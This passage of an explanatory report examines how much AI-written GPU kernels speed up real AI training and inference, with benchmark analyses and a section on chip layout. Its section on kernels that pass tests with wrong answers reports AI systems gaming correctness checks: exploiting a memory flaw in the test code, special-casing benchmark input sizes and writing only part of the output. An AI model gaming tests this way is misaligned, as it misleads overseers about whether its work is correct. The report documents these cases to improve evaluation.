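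An edit to the attention code could break the calculation, so the evaluator compared each new version with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. That last step takes a lot of expert time, which limits how many such changes a company can safely adopt. Google DeepMind says it put the tiling heuristic into production, but for attention it says only that the improvements could be built into compilers.

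The result was measured on one configuration of one model, during inference on GPUs. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, but the result is sometimes listed beside the 1% as if both had made Gemini's training faster. The result also does not include an estimate of how much faster the whole model ran.

### Why the 48-multiplication algorithm is a separate result

AlphaEvolve's new algorithm for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices is even easier to confuse with the training result. Google DeepMind announced both at once, and both concern matrix multiplication. It described the tiling work behind the training result as finding "smarter ways to divide a large matrix multiplication operation", which could also describe Strassen's algorithm, since that cuts matrices into blocks.

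The ordinary method uses 64 multiplications to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. Strassen's algorithm uses 49 and AlphaEvolve's uses 48, but both need more additions than the ordinary method. Both also work on large matrices by treating each block of the matrix as a single number and then splitting that block again, so the savings multiply at every level. Going from 49 to 48 removes about 2% of the multiplications per level.

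A kernel with better tiles does the same number of multiplications as before, but it runs faster because it keeps the matrix unit supplied with data.

The searches were also separate. For the 4 × 4 problem, AlphaEvolve evolved an optimization program that looked for algorithms with few multiplications, and the evaluator counted the multiplications instead of timing a kernel. Google DeepMind doesn't report using the 48-multiplication algorithm to train Gemini.

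### How Meta's KernelEvolve writes kernels for ads models

Meta has applied a similar method to far more kernels. *KernelEvolve* (2026), a paper from the company, describes a system that writes kernels for the models that choose ads for Facebook and Instagram. Meta often has more than 1,500 of these models, running on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own accelerator, MTIA. A kernel written for one kind of chip usually has to be redesigned for another. Each kernel takes an expert two to eight weeks, and a new generation of hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months.

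Meta's ads models use more than 200 operations to prepare their input data, and most chips come without kernels for them. If a single kernel is missing, Meta may have to run that step on separate CPU servers, and the extra network traffic adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to a request that has to finish in under 100. A kernel can therefore be valuable even if it isn't fast, because it lets the whole model run on the accelerator.

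An engineer gives KernelEvolve an operation, a chip and a performance goal. A language model then writes a candidate kernel, usually in Triton, a programming language that compilers can translate for all three kinds of chip. The score is the candidate's speedup over a standard version compiled by the PyTorch framework, so a candidate that runs twice as fast scores 2. A kernel that crashes or gives wrong answers scores zero.

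KernelEvolve arranges candidate kernels in a tree, with each new kernel attached to the one it came from. It can expand the best kernel so far, try less explored branches or keep a varied population, much as AlphaEvolve does. For each attempt, the language model may use the parent kernel's history, compare the parent with its siblings or start afresh if the search is stuck.

The feedback includes more than a single score. Profiling tools record where the time went, and a language model uses their output to write a report for the next prompt on the likely cause of any slowness, such as too much traffic to main memory. In published runs of 50 steps on simple operations, the first ten attempts were independent and the rest used feedback. For the cosine function, feedback raised the best speedup from 2.8 to 3.05 times. For division, the speedup stayed close to 1 throughout, which suggests that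 the compiler's version was already about as fast as it could be.

KernelEvolve also has a library of more than 100 documents on hardware, along with general advice on writing and debugging kernels, and uses an index to find the relevant ones. For example, if a kernel on an Nvidia H100 is waiting for memory, the system retrieves the documents on that chip's memory features and adds them to the prompt.

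The documents are essential for MTIA, Meta's proprietary chip, because language models' training data contained almost nothing about it. Without them, the models write code as if for a GPU, and it either fails to compile or gives wrong results. With them, the models can use features such as the chip's built-in lookup tables for common functions. People therefore still have to write good documentation to prepare a new chip for KernelEvolve, but this is much less work than writing thousands of kernels.

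The evaluator runs each candidate and a plain PyTorch version of the same operation on a set of test inputs, then compares the outputs. Meta calls this a check of "bitwise accuracy" in an engineering post, meaning that every digit must match, but *KernelEvolve* allows small differences, which is normal for this kind of arithmetic. The rules also forbid the model from passing off a call to an existing library as a new kernel.

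These tests can catch many errors, but they don't cover every possible input. KernelEvolve changes the calculation itself, so it lacks the guarantee that Gemini's kernel had. Meta does not describe a proof or an expert review of every kernel like the one Google DeepMind had for its attention code.

### What Meta gained, and for which models

Meta reports that KernelEvolve sped up two whole ads models. On Nvidia GPUs, it raised the inference throughput of the Andromeda model, the amount of work it handles per second, by more than 60% over a version that already used PyTorch's compiler and the chip makers' own optimized libraries. On MTIA, it raised the training throughput of another model by more than 25%, but Meta doesn't give the baseline.

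Both are end-to-end gains, and both are much larger than Gemini's 1%. A 60% increase in throughput means each request takes 37.5% less machine time. By Amdahl's law, the kernels that KernelEvolve replaced must have taken at least 37.5% of the original time, even if the new ones took no time. The same reasoning gives at least 20% for the training result. KernelEvolve must therefore have replaced kernels that made up a large part of each model's work, whereas AlphaEvolve tuned a kernel that took about 5% of Gemini's.

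How well the starting code was optimized probably matters too. MTIA is a young chip with few expert programmers, and ads models contain many unusual operations that nobody had optimized. If the MTIA baseline included such code, part of the 25% may come from routine optimization that engineers hadn't yet done. Google's engineers had more reason to tune Gemini's main kernels by hand because each run is expensive.

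*KernelEvolve* gives more detail on individual kernels, including a convolution that summarizes a user's recent activity. The table shows how long the convolution took on an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. PyTorch can do the same calculation directly, or faster with a common trick that treats the data as two-dimensional.

| Shape (batch × channels in × channels out × length) | PyTorch, direct | PyTorch, with the trick | KernelEvolve |
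|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 × 96 × 96 × 200, used in production | 0.342 ms | 0.241 ms | 0.149 ms |
| 32 × 256 × 256 × 1024 | 0.079 ms | 0.055 ms | 0.060 ms |
| 64 × 768 × 768 × 1024 | 0.715 ms | 0.554 ms | 1.128 ms |

On the production shape, the new kernel is 2.3 times as fast as the direct version but only 1.62 times as fast as the better one, so much of the apparent gain depends on the choice of baseline. On the largest shape, it takes about twice as long as the better version. Meta intended the kernel to be specialized for the shapes it uses, but a change to the model's dimensions could erase the gain and require another search. Meta can probably accept that, since a search takes hours and expert tuning takes weeks.

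In issue 439 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) calls KernelEvolve a neat example of AI systems that have become good enough to automate and speed up parts of AI development. That description is fair, but it leaves open which AI gets better. Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Meta's own CWM and Llama models write the kernels, which speed up the models that choose ads. Faster ads models don't directly improve the models that write kernels, though they may earn Meta more money, some of which may pay for AI research.

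Two partial exceptions are the speedups of 4.6 and 3.3 times that *KernelEvolve* reports for parts of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from the same family as one of the models that wrote the kernels. Both are for separate operations during inference, and the paper gives no figure for the whole model.

The other exception is a direct attempt to build a loop. KernelEvolve saves a record of each search, including the code, reasoning and measured speeds. Meta uses these records to train smaller language models to write kernels, with the measured speed as the reward. It expects better models to find better kernels in fewer steps, and those searches to produce better training data. KernelEvolve also stores successful techniques in its library for later searches. Both methods would make the system better at its own task, but Meta has not published measurements of how much the kernels improve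 from one round to the next. The loop would also stop once the kernels could not be improved further, and the results for division show that some already have almost no room for improvement.

### Klarna's doubled training speed

The largest production gain in training speed comes from Klarna, a payments company that used AlphaEvolve to search through nearly 6,000 programs. Google DeepMind reports that the search doubled the training speed of one of Klarna's largest Transformer models and improved the model's quality. Klarna trains such models on billions of payment events, according to *Rex Lin*, Google Cloud's profile of the data scientist who led the project.

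As a regulated financial company, Klarna must be able to reproduce its results exactly. This rules out some fast GPU methods whose outputs vary slightly from run to run, which makes doubling the speed harder.

Klarna's result also differs in kind from Gemini's. Klarna's engineers say in the announcement by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius that the search found "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". A new architecture is a different model, so the doubled speed may combine more efficient code with a design that needs less arithmetic. That is acceptable if the new model is at least as good, and Klarna says it is better. But the evaluator had to measure each trained model's quality as well as its speed, and the result depends on how well it measured both. Nobody has published the original code, the quality measure or the size of the improvement in quality.

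Klarna's 100% and Gemini's 1% are not directly comparable, mainly because the baseline is missing. To double the speed of a training run, changes must affect at least half of its running time. A search can do that if the original program has a large inefficiency or if the search is allowed to redesign the model. Gemini's researchers gave AlphaEvolve one kernel and, in effect, let it change only the tiles.

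Other customers have used AlphaEvolve for scientific computing. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, reports that AlphaEvolve made its machine-learned force fields about four times as fast in training and use. These force fields are neural networks that predict the forces between atoms, so that a simulation doesn't have to calculate them from quantum physics. Oak Ridge National Laboratory connected AlphaEvolve to its Frontier supercomputer, where AlphaEvolve compiled and tested GPU kernels on the machine's AMD chips. The laboratory called this "an encouraging first step" and gave no speedup figure.

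All of these figures come from customer statements in Google's announcements, which naturally feature successes. They show that the method can find large gains in code outside Google, but not how often it fails to find them. None of the models involved helps to run AlphaEvolve.

### OpenAI's models and the cost of running them

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, rewrote the production kernels that it runs on when serving users. OpenAI had trained the model to write kernels in Triton and in Gluon, a related language that gives more control over the hardware. The rewrite and the model's other kernel improvements reduced the end-to-end cost of serving by 20%, so the same budget covers 25% more work.

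Sol also improved its own draft model, a small model that guesses the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. When the guesses are right, the large model produces several tokens in roughly the time it takes to produce one. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's structure, launched the training runs, and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. OpenAI says that this made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

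The 20% figure is more informative than a kernel speedup because it includes everything the kernels did not affect. However, OpenAI does not say what the starting point was or how much its engineers contributed. It says that Sol worked autonomously on the kernels, but that in the wider effort its team used Sol to analyze traffic and test ideas. OpenAI also invested in tools for checking the results, including FpSan, an open-source program that helps verify the arithmetic in AI-written kernels.

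These savings are in inference, and the model's training was already complete. But cheaper inference can reduce the cost of training the next model. The research firm SemiAnalysis explains that in one common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training then favors the better ones. Generating those answers is inference, and it uses a large part of the computing. If OpenAI generates them with the same kernels it uses to serve customers, some of the 20% carries over to training. Sol's own kernel experiments would become cheaper for the same reason. OpenAI reports no figure for either effect.

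There is also some evidence that newer models are better at this work. OpenAI tests its models on a set of internal research tasks, which include optimizing kernels and training recipes, debugging research systems and improving another model. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Sol scored 16 points higher on these tasks than GPT-5.5. A recursive loop requires better models to be better at optimization, but the score combines several kinds of task and doesn't measure how much faster Sol's kernels were.

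OpenAI has since had its models write code for its first custom accelerator, a chip built for inference. In the company's tests, reported in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as existing code by human experts on some attention and mixture-of-experts blocks from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. Mixture-of-experts blocks are hard to run efficiently because they send each token through only a few of the model's many subnetworks.

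Expert code is a harder baseline to beat than a compiler's output. But the experts were working on a new chip, so their code may have been further from the hardware's limit than mature GPU code would be. OpenAI also states that the figures apply to selected blocks, not the full model. When it published them in August 2026, it had not yet deployed the chip and planned to begin by the end of the year.

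The chip tests also measured how quickly the team could get new models running, which is closer to a measure of research speed. Using OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-Astra, the team got three open-weight models that were not in the original plan running at high performance on Jalapeño within two months. Slow software support is one of the main obstacles to using a new chip, and Meta makes the same argument for KernelEvolve on MTIA. If AI systems can remove much of that delay, developers can use new hardware sooner, even when the AI-written kernels are no faster than an expert's.

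Anthropic has reported the effect of its models mostly in terms of code. Claude writes 80% of the company's code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent, Claude Code. Some of that code presumably runs training, but Claude's share of the code doesn't show how much training time it saves, because a thousand lines for an internal dashboard raise that share more than a ten-line kernel change that speeds up training.

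Anthropic nevertheless restricts Claude's help with training code. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's report on the models' abilities and risks. In the quoted passage, the company says it has limited Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, such as those involving pretraining pipelines, training systems spread over many machines, and accelerator design. It attributes this decision to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Anthropic evidently considers that ability important enough to withhold from competitors, though the passage includes no measurement of it.

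## How much of a reported kernel speedup survives in real use

Google, Meta and OpenAI measured some of their kernel gains in production. Most other published speedups come from benchmarks that time one kernel by itself, and some of these kernels run tens or hundreds of times as fast as the code they replace. A training run may gain almost nothing from such a kernel, because the kernel may give wrong answers, the code it replaced may have been needlessly slow, or the operation may take up only a small part of the run.

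### How researchers test kernel generators

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) became the standard benchmark. It has 250 tasks, each a short PyTorch program. A hundred consist of a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, another hundred combine several operations, and the remaining 50 are whole neural networks. A language model receives the program and the exact size of its inputs, and has to return a faster program that does the same calculation.

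The benchmark checks correctness by running both programs on five random inputs and comparing the outputs. It also times both programs. The usual score is the share of tasks on which the new program is correct and faster than PyTorch.

In early 2025, the best reasoning models managed this on fewer than 20% of the tasks. Many of their kernels crashed or gave wrong results. When models could revise their kernels using error messages and timings, the best score on tasks with several operations rose from 36% to 72%.

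Models have improved since then. In September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91% of 56 single-operation tasks. On 22 of the 56, its kernel also beat the fastest of three PyTorch baselines, and a separate test confirmed each speedup. The median kernel among those 22 was 1.235 times as fast as PyTorch. The best open-weight model they tried was correct on 30% of the tasks and had three confirmed speedups.

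### CompoundingKernel and the shortage of measurements

Larger speedups come from systems that search for a long time. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, from Amazon, that held first place on three public leaderboards on November 11, 2026. The leaderboards belong to SOL-ExecBench, an Nvidia benchmark whose 235 problems come from 124 real models and run on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chip.

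CompoundingKernel keeps an archive of every correct kernel it has found for a problem. A controller reads the archive, picks a kernel to build on and gives another agent one change to try. That agent edits, compiles and times the code. Ordinary software then checks the result and archives it if it is correct. The design resembles AlphaEvolve's, except that a language model chooses which program to build on. Claude Opus 5.5 is both the controller and the other agent, and its parameters don't change during the search.

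The archive is useful because a slow kernel can lead to a fast one. On one problem, the controller called for a new attention design when the kernel it was building on was 9.71 times as fast as the baseline. The first attempt was only 1.52 times as fast as the baseline. A second agent repaired it, and a third combined it with the best existing kernel, which raised the record from 12.93 to 13.97 times the baseline speed. Later kernels built on this design reached 27.36 times.

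On the 209 problems of the three leaderboards, CompoundingKernel's kernels are on average 4.40 times as fast as Nvidia's PyTorch baseline. The average is a geometric mean, the usual choice for speedups, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out. The median is 3.78, so the average is not due to a few extreme results.

SOL-ExecBench also estimates how much room for improvement is left. For each problem, Nvidia calculates the shortest time that the hardware allows. With *b* for the baseline's time, *k* for the new kernel's time and *m* for this minimum, the score is

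score = (*b* − *m*) / ((*k* − *m*) + (*b* − *m*))

Suppose the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the minimum possible time is 1 millisecond. A kernel that also takes 10 milliseconds scores 0.5, one that takes 2.5 scores 0.86, and a perfect one, which takes 1, scores 1. On the leaderboards for single and combined operations, perfect kernels would be about ten times as fast as the baseline, while CompoundingKernel's are 4.0 and 3.6 times as fast, respectively. Kernels for this chip could therefore keep improving for a while, but only up to a fixed limit.

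More than a thousand agents worked at once, but the way they shared GPUs seems to have limited the work more than their number did. Early in the run, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time, because each request reserved a GPU even while a CPU was compiling the code. After Qu and colleagues moved compilation out of the reserved time and made a few other changes, the same GPUs tested 3.6 times as many kernels per hour.

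A second experiment compared the controller with a conventional search program. In equal time, the controller found a better kernel on 35 of 38 problems, but it also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. With equal numbers of attempts, it was ahead on only 15. Qu and colleagues conclude that the supply of reliable measurements limits the search more than the number of agents does, but they have not tested this by varying the number of agents.

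Other companies have similar queues. On the platform that *KREX* (2026) describes, users submit more than 300,000 kernel tests a day. At peak hours, the waiting requests would need 4.8 times as many GPUs as the platform has, although the reserved GPUs are idle most of the time. Timings are also noisy, so a reliable measurement takes many repetitions. *KernelBrain* (Che and Peng, 2026) times most candidates briefly and repeats the measurement only for promising ones.

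This matters for a recursive loop because a better model can speed up only part of the search. It may need fewer attempts, but each attempt still has to run on a chip. Engineers can remove much of the waiting with better scheduling, but only once. The search also has diminishing returns. In CompoundingKernel's run, the first 2% of candidates produced 81% of the total gain, measured by the system's own scores.

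### Kernels that pass the test with wrong answers

In February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for GPUs. The company reported that the system's kernels beat PyTorch on about 75% of operations. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outside analysts could not reproduce the claimed speedups. Sakana AI then admitted that the system had sometimes bypassed the correctness check by exploiting a memory flaw in the test code.

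*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the company's researchers, shows kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The researchers' revised system averaged a speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but the average fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known loopholes. Their new benchmark tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting weights.

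Some loopholes require no tampering. KernelBench accepts an output if every number differs from the correct one by no more than a fixed amount (0.01 for 16-bit numbers) plus a small percentage of the correct number. Agarwal and colleagues found that on 4 of 60 tasks, every correct number is so small that an output of all zeros passes.

One of these tasks applies softmax to a table with 393,216 columns. Softmax makes each row add up to 1, so a typical correct value is about 0.0000025, roughly four thousand times smaller than the tolerance. In the researchers' own results, one kernel applied softmax separately to each block of 1,024 columns instead of to the whole row, so each row added up to 384. The kernel still passed the correctness check with a speedup of 1.741, and the researchers considered it their best result for two days.

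Another kernel passed with a 283x speedup after writing only 0.3% of its output. The researchers investigated it because softmax has to move the whole table through memory, which makes that speed physically impossible. KernelBench's check for cheating missed both kernels because it looks for calls to existing libraries, and these kernels made none. Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring error relative to the size of the correct output, checking how much of the output the kernel wrote, and testing known properties, such as whether softmax rows add up to 1. Any of these would have caught both kernels.

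Models can also exploit the random inputs. KernelBench draws them from between 0 and 1, so they are never negative. One task is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found that GPT-5.5 had written a program that returns the input unchanged if it has the exact dimensions used in the benchmark, for a 374-fold speedup. For any other dimensions, the program runs a genuine kernel.

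Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, and the negative numbers exposed this shortcut. They then had two language models inspect the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch. The researchers reviewed the cases that both models flagged and confirmed four cheats. Better tests seem to remove most fake speedups. When tests are weak, even a few fakes can distort an average, because a kernel that skips the work can appear hundreds of times as fast.

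CompoundingKernel also found such shortcuts during its search, so its developers added checks to block them, including tests on extreme values and on input sizes not in the benchmark. One kernel passed at every size but failed on extreme values. The team replaced it with a robust one, which cut the speedup on that problem from 1.62x to about 0.48x at the time. The benchmark's own site accepted all 235 final kernels as correct.

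These tests do not prove that a kernel is correct. The median kernel has about 7,000 lines, too many for people to review at the rate the agents write them, and the formal verification tools that Qu and colleagues examined do not cover Blackwell's newest features. A wrong kernel usually returns plausible numbers instead of crashing, so it could harm a training run for some time before anyone noticed. Google avoided this risk with Gemini's kernel by changing only the tile sizes.

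### Speedups over a slow baseline

A correct kernel can still look better than it is if the PyTorch version it is compared with is slower than it needs to be. By default, PyTorch does not use the matrix units in Nvidia's GPUs to multiply 32-bit numbers. A single setting turns on TF32, a mode that uses these units and rounds the inputs slightly. KernelBench leaves this setting off, so a generated program that turns on TF32 can appear much faster, even if it calls the same Nvidia library as PyTorch.

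Zhang and colleagues turned on TF32 for the PyTorch baseline and tested seven frontier models from May 2026. Each model had five independent attempts per task, and the fastest correct one counted. With the original baseline and tests, GPT-5.5 averaged a speedup of 1.43. With TF32 and the hidden tests, it averaged 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average, though they were faster on 53% of the tasks. Under these conditions, none of the seven models averaged above 1 on any of the three groups of tasks.

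On tasks that combine several operations, the setting accounts for most of this drop. The new baseline alone reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests reduced it only slightly further, to 0.85. The hidden tests mattered more on single operations, which include more functions like ReLU.

The result depends on number format, however. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the matrix units by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.90 on single operations, 1.63 on combinations and 1.12 on whole networks. The matrix multiplications finish sooner, so moving intermediate results takes a larger share of the time, and a kernel that fuses several operations avoids much of that movement. These figures are more relevant to AI training than the 0.88, because large models mostly train with 16-bit numbers.

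Even the 1.63 speedup was measured against a fairly easy baseline, because PyTorch was running one operation at a time. Its compiler, torch.compile, can fuse operations automatically. *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used the compiler as the baseline for all 250 tasks. Its search, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, achieved average speedups of 1.40 on single operations, 1.15 on combinations of operations and 1.07 on whole networks. A few large gains raised these averages, and the median speedup was between 1.00 and 1.01 in every group.

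The largest speedup, 88.6 times, came from a task that multiplies by a diagonal matrix, where nearly all the entries are zero. The PyTorch program does the full multiplication, while the new one just scales each row. The simplification is correct and useful, but engineers working on a real model would probably have made it already. Another 17 of the improved programs used, or may have used, lower precision than the baseline. If those count as no gain, the average speedups fall to 1.14, 1.07 and 1.04.

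A kernel's reported speedup depends heavily on the baseline. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports kernels that a Baidu team made for a contest on the B200. One of them was 21,078 times as fast as the PyTorch reference. FlashInfer, an existing library of expert kernels, was already 1,539 times as fast as that reference, so the new kernel improved on existing expert code by a factor of 13.7.

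CompoundingKernel's speedup also depends on the baseline and the GPUs' clock speed. Its kernels were 11.2 times as fast as torch.compile on the team's own GPUs, but 4.47 times as fast as the official baseline when measured on the benchmark's site. The official baseline is about twice as fast as torch.compile, and the team's GPUs ran at a higher clock speed than the site's.

Qu and colleagues' figure of 4.40 and Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.88 can both be right. A newer model reached 4.40 through a long search, on a chip whose features most libraries do not yet fully use. Zhang and colleagues had models write kernels without any feedback for the H200, an older chip with mature libraries.

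### How much running time new kernels can reach

A correct kernel that is faster than a fair baseline can still save little time if its operation takes up a small share of the total running time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore profiled three kinds of model and categorized every kernel. They counted Nvidia's library kernels for matrix multiplication and convolution, along with FlashAttention, as already optimal. The addressable fraction is the share of running time spent in operations that new kernels could plausibly improve, such as normalization, softmax and table lookups.

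| Workload | Already optimal | Addressable | Estimated time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, inference | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.32% |
| Qwen 14B, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.39% |
| Qwen 14B, inference | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.49% |
| DLRM recommender, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 6.21% |
| ResNet-50 image classifier, inference | 36.8% | 46.1% | no estimate |
| ResNet-50 image classifier, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | no estimate |
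| DLRM recommender, inference | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.63% |

The first three rows are Transformers, with addressable fractions between 8.9% and 16.8%. The largest model has the smallest fraction because its matrix multiplications are larger and take up more of the time. This counts against a recursive loop, since the models that write kernels are themselves large Transformers.

The estimates in the last column come from Amdahl's law. In training the Qwen model, for example, 16.1% of the time is addressable. Agarwal and colleagues assume that new kernels are faster on 41.7% of the addressable work, or 6.7% of the total time. If those kernels are 1.552 times as fast, they cut that time by 1 − 1/1.552, or 35.6%. This saves 6.7% × 0.356, or about 2.4%, of the total training time.

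Both assumptions come from a test on kernels for recommender models, so they are probably too generous for a Transformer. On KernelBench, the researchers use a win rate of 37% and a typical speedup of 1.235, which lowers the saving to about 1.1%, and to about 0.6% for the 70-billion-parameter model. This agrees with the limit of roughly 1% they give for Transformers elsewhere in the same work. Both calculations also assume the winning kernels take up as much time, on average, as the others.

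Recommenders have more to gain because one kind of operation can take up much of their running time. They look up users and products in large tables, and one lookup kernel accounts for 37.4% of DLRM's inference time. Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 new tasks to test such operations, and GPT-5.6 beat PyTorch on five. The model's best kernel combined eight table lookups into one and was 6.9 times as fast as PyTorch. Meta's production gains on ads models were much larger than the 8.63% estimate, which suggests that long searches on less-optimized code can do better than single attempts on a benchmark.

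The main weakness of the addressable fraction is that it assumes the most important kernels can't be improved. Under these definitions, a matrix multiplication kernel like the one AlphaEvolve tuned for Gemini would probably count as already optimal, and so would FlashAttention, which AlphaEvolve made 32% faster on one model. If search can make matrix multiplication 3% faster, that saves about as much of the Qwen training run as the estimate for all the addressable operations together. The 1% estimate is reasonable for work that doesn't change the kernels in the main libraries, but it is not a limit on kernel improvement in general.

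### What happens inside whole models

A program can gain less than Amdahl's law predicts, because a new kernel can interfere with the rest of the program. KernelOPT produced a kernel that was 30.75 times as fast on its own, but the program containing it ran slightly slower than before. Poddar and colleagues have separate timings for individual kernels in 126 tasks. In 37 of these, at least one kernel got faster but the full program did not.

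*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a kernel's speedup survives in production software. Its benchmark has 384 tasks from 47 model architectures. It compares each new kernel with the one that production systems use, then runs the new kernel inside the complete model on real requests. The tasks build on one another, so an agent writing a kernel for a whole layer can use its own kernels for the operations within that layer.

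The five agents tested included Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and systems that did well in a kernel-writing contest. They worked for 6,900 hours in total and wrote kernels for 11 models. Measured individually, the kernels from four of the agents ran on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as production kernels, depending on the agent and the type of task.

When the researchers put each agent's successful kernels into the models, only 22 of 110 combinations ran correctly. Some kernels could not pass through PyTorch's compiler. Others crashed on input sizes that the separate tests had not included. A few passed every separate test and ran without crashing but ruined the output, so an image generator produced only texture.

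The researchers removed the kernels that caused failures and measured again. The remaining kernels changed end-to-end speed by average factors of 0.96 to 1.25 across model types. Gains were largest where the new kernels took up most of the running time, with speedups of up to 2.2x on the object detector YOLOv10 and 1.7x on OpenFold3, which predicts protein structures. Large language models stayed within 6% of their original speed.

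Kernels can also conflict with one another. Of the whole-layer kernels that worked on their own, 37% gave wrong results when the agent's lower-level kernels were also running. One kernel was 30.3 times as fast as the original when used alone but only 7.2 times as fast in combination. When the agents instead wrote the higher-level kernels on top of their finished lower-level ones, the number that worked rose from 45 to 80.

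The separate tests also ranked the agents wrongly. Claude Code matched or beat KDA, one of the contest systems, at every level, but its kernels worked in only six of the 11 models, while KDA's worked in all of them. Both used the same Claude model, but KDA added a process for planning and review. Making kernels that work in a real system therefore depends on more than a model's ability to write fast code, and a better model alone may not raise the end-to-end gain.

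### Where the studies may underestimate the gains

None of these studies covers the training of a frontier model. Agarwal and colleagues profiled the training of only one Transformer, on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. FastKernels and KernelBench-Verified each measure only inference, and on only one type of GPU. Training, unlike inference, needs kernels for the backward pass, where Lange and colleagues found smaller speedups than for the forward pass. A frontier run also spends time exchanging data among thousands of chips, which most kernel benchmarks don't measure.

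When a training run is as expensive as Gemini's, even a 1% saving can cover the cost of a long search for faster kernels. Companies that train frontier models can also search over their own operations and input sizes, as Google did, instead of using benchmark tasks.

The results for common language models are low partly because engineers have spent years working on the libraries for them, while newer operations have had less of this work. In the Baidu team's contest results, the speedup over FlashInfer was 29.7x for sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the others, and 1.62x for mixture-of-experts layers, which are more established.

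People contributed a lot to those results by choosing reference code, giving directions when the agents got stuck and deciding which kernels to keep. Shui and colleagues also ran a fully automatic search on the same five operations. Its kernels were all slower than the ones made with human help, and two were slower than FlashInfer. On one operation, the automatic search's kernel ran at 1.03 times FlashInfer's speed, while the kernel made with human help reached 13.7 times.

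New chips also leave room for large speedups. Most combined and low-precision operations still have no library kernel that uses Blackwell's fastest features, which helps explain CompoundingKernel's average speedups of 9.19x on low-precision problems and about 4x on the other two leaderboards. Qu and colleagues expect smaller gains when they put their kernels into a system that serves language models, because such systems already use well-tuned libraries.

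Such libraries can take years to arrive. Ouyang and colleagues point out that FlashAttention appeared five years after the Transformer, and that engineers needed another two years to adapt it to Nvidia's Hopper chips. AI-written kernels could shorten that wait for new architectures and new chips. The benefit may be large early in a chip's life and shrink as the libraries catch up, so a benchmark on a mature chip will show little of it.

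## AI in chip layout and circuit design

Besides writing faster kernels for existing chips, AI systems can help design new chips. Google has used two such systems to help design its TPUs. AlphaChip, from 2020, is a neural network that arranges the large blocks on a chip's surface. AlphaEvolve rewrites the code that describes the circuits. A better chip helps every program that runs on it, but it takes years to develop. It is also hard to tell how much either system has improved Google's chips, and researchers have argued about AlphaChip since 2022.

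### From circuit code to a finished chip

Chip designers describe a circuit in code, usually Verilog or a similar language. This description, called RTL (register-transfer level), specifies which values the circuit stores and how it computes new ones at each clock tick, but not where anything sits on the chip. Synthesis software translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of components and the connections between them.

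Most of the components are standard cells, tiny circuits that each perform a simple logical operation or store one bit. A large block can contain millions. The rest are macros, much bigger ready-made parts such as memories. Designers place the macros first, and software then fits the standard cells around them, adds the network that distributes the clock signal, and routes the wires. The design tools calculate the area and power use and check that every signal arrives in time for the next clock tick. If the results are poor, the designers go back to an earlier step. Once the design passes every check, they send it to the factory, a step called tape-out.

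AI is now used at several of these stages. Gupta and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find cache policies, which are part of the architecture that designers settle before writing RTL. AlphaEvolve has also changed circuits by editing the RTL, and AlphaChip places macros. An RTL edit still goes through all the later tools, which sometimes make the same improvement on their own.

Macro placement matters because wires take up space, use power and delay signals. Two memories that exchange a lot of data should be close together, but if too many blocks crowd into one area, there is no room for the wires. With 100 different macros and 1,000 possible positions, there are more than 10²⁹⁰ ways to assign them. To find out how good a layout is, designers have to place all the standard cells and route all the wires, which takes too long to do for every candidate layout.

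### How AlphaChip arranges the blocks

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, described AlphaChip in the journal *Nature*. It uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaTensor, with a reward for each finished layout. Slides by the EDA Lab, a research group at NTU in Taiwan, outline the method, which has five main steps:

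1. Software groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the chip's surface into a grid.
2. A graph neural network reads the netlist. It treats components as points and connections as lines between them, and it turns each component's size and connections into a short list of numbers.
3. Using these numbers, AlphaChip chooses a grid cell for one macro, then for the next, until it has placed them all.
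4. A simpler program positions the clusters of standard cells, pulling connected ones together and pushing overlapping ones apart.
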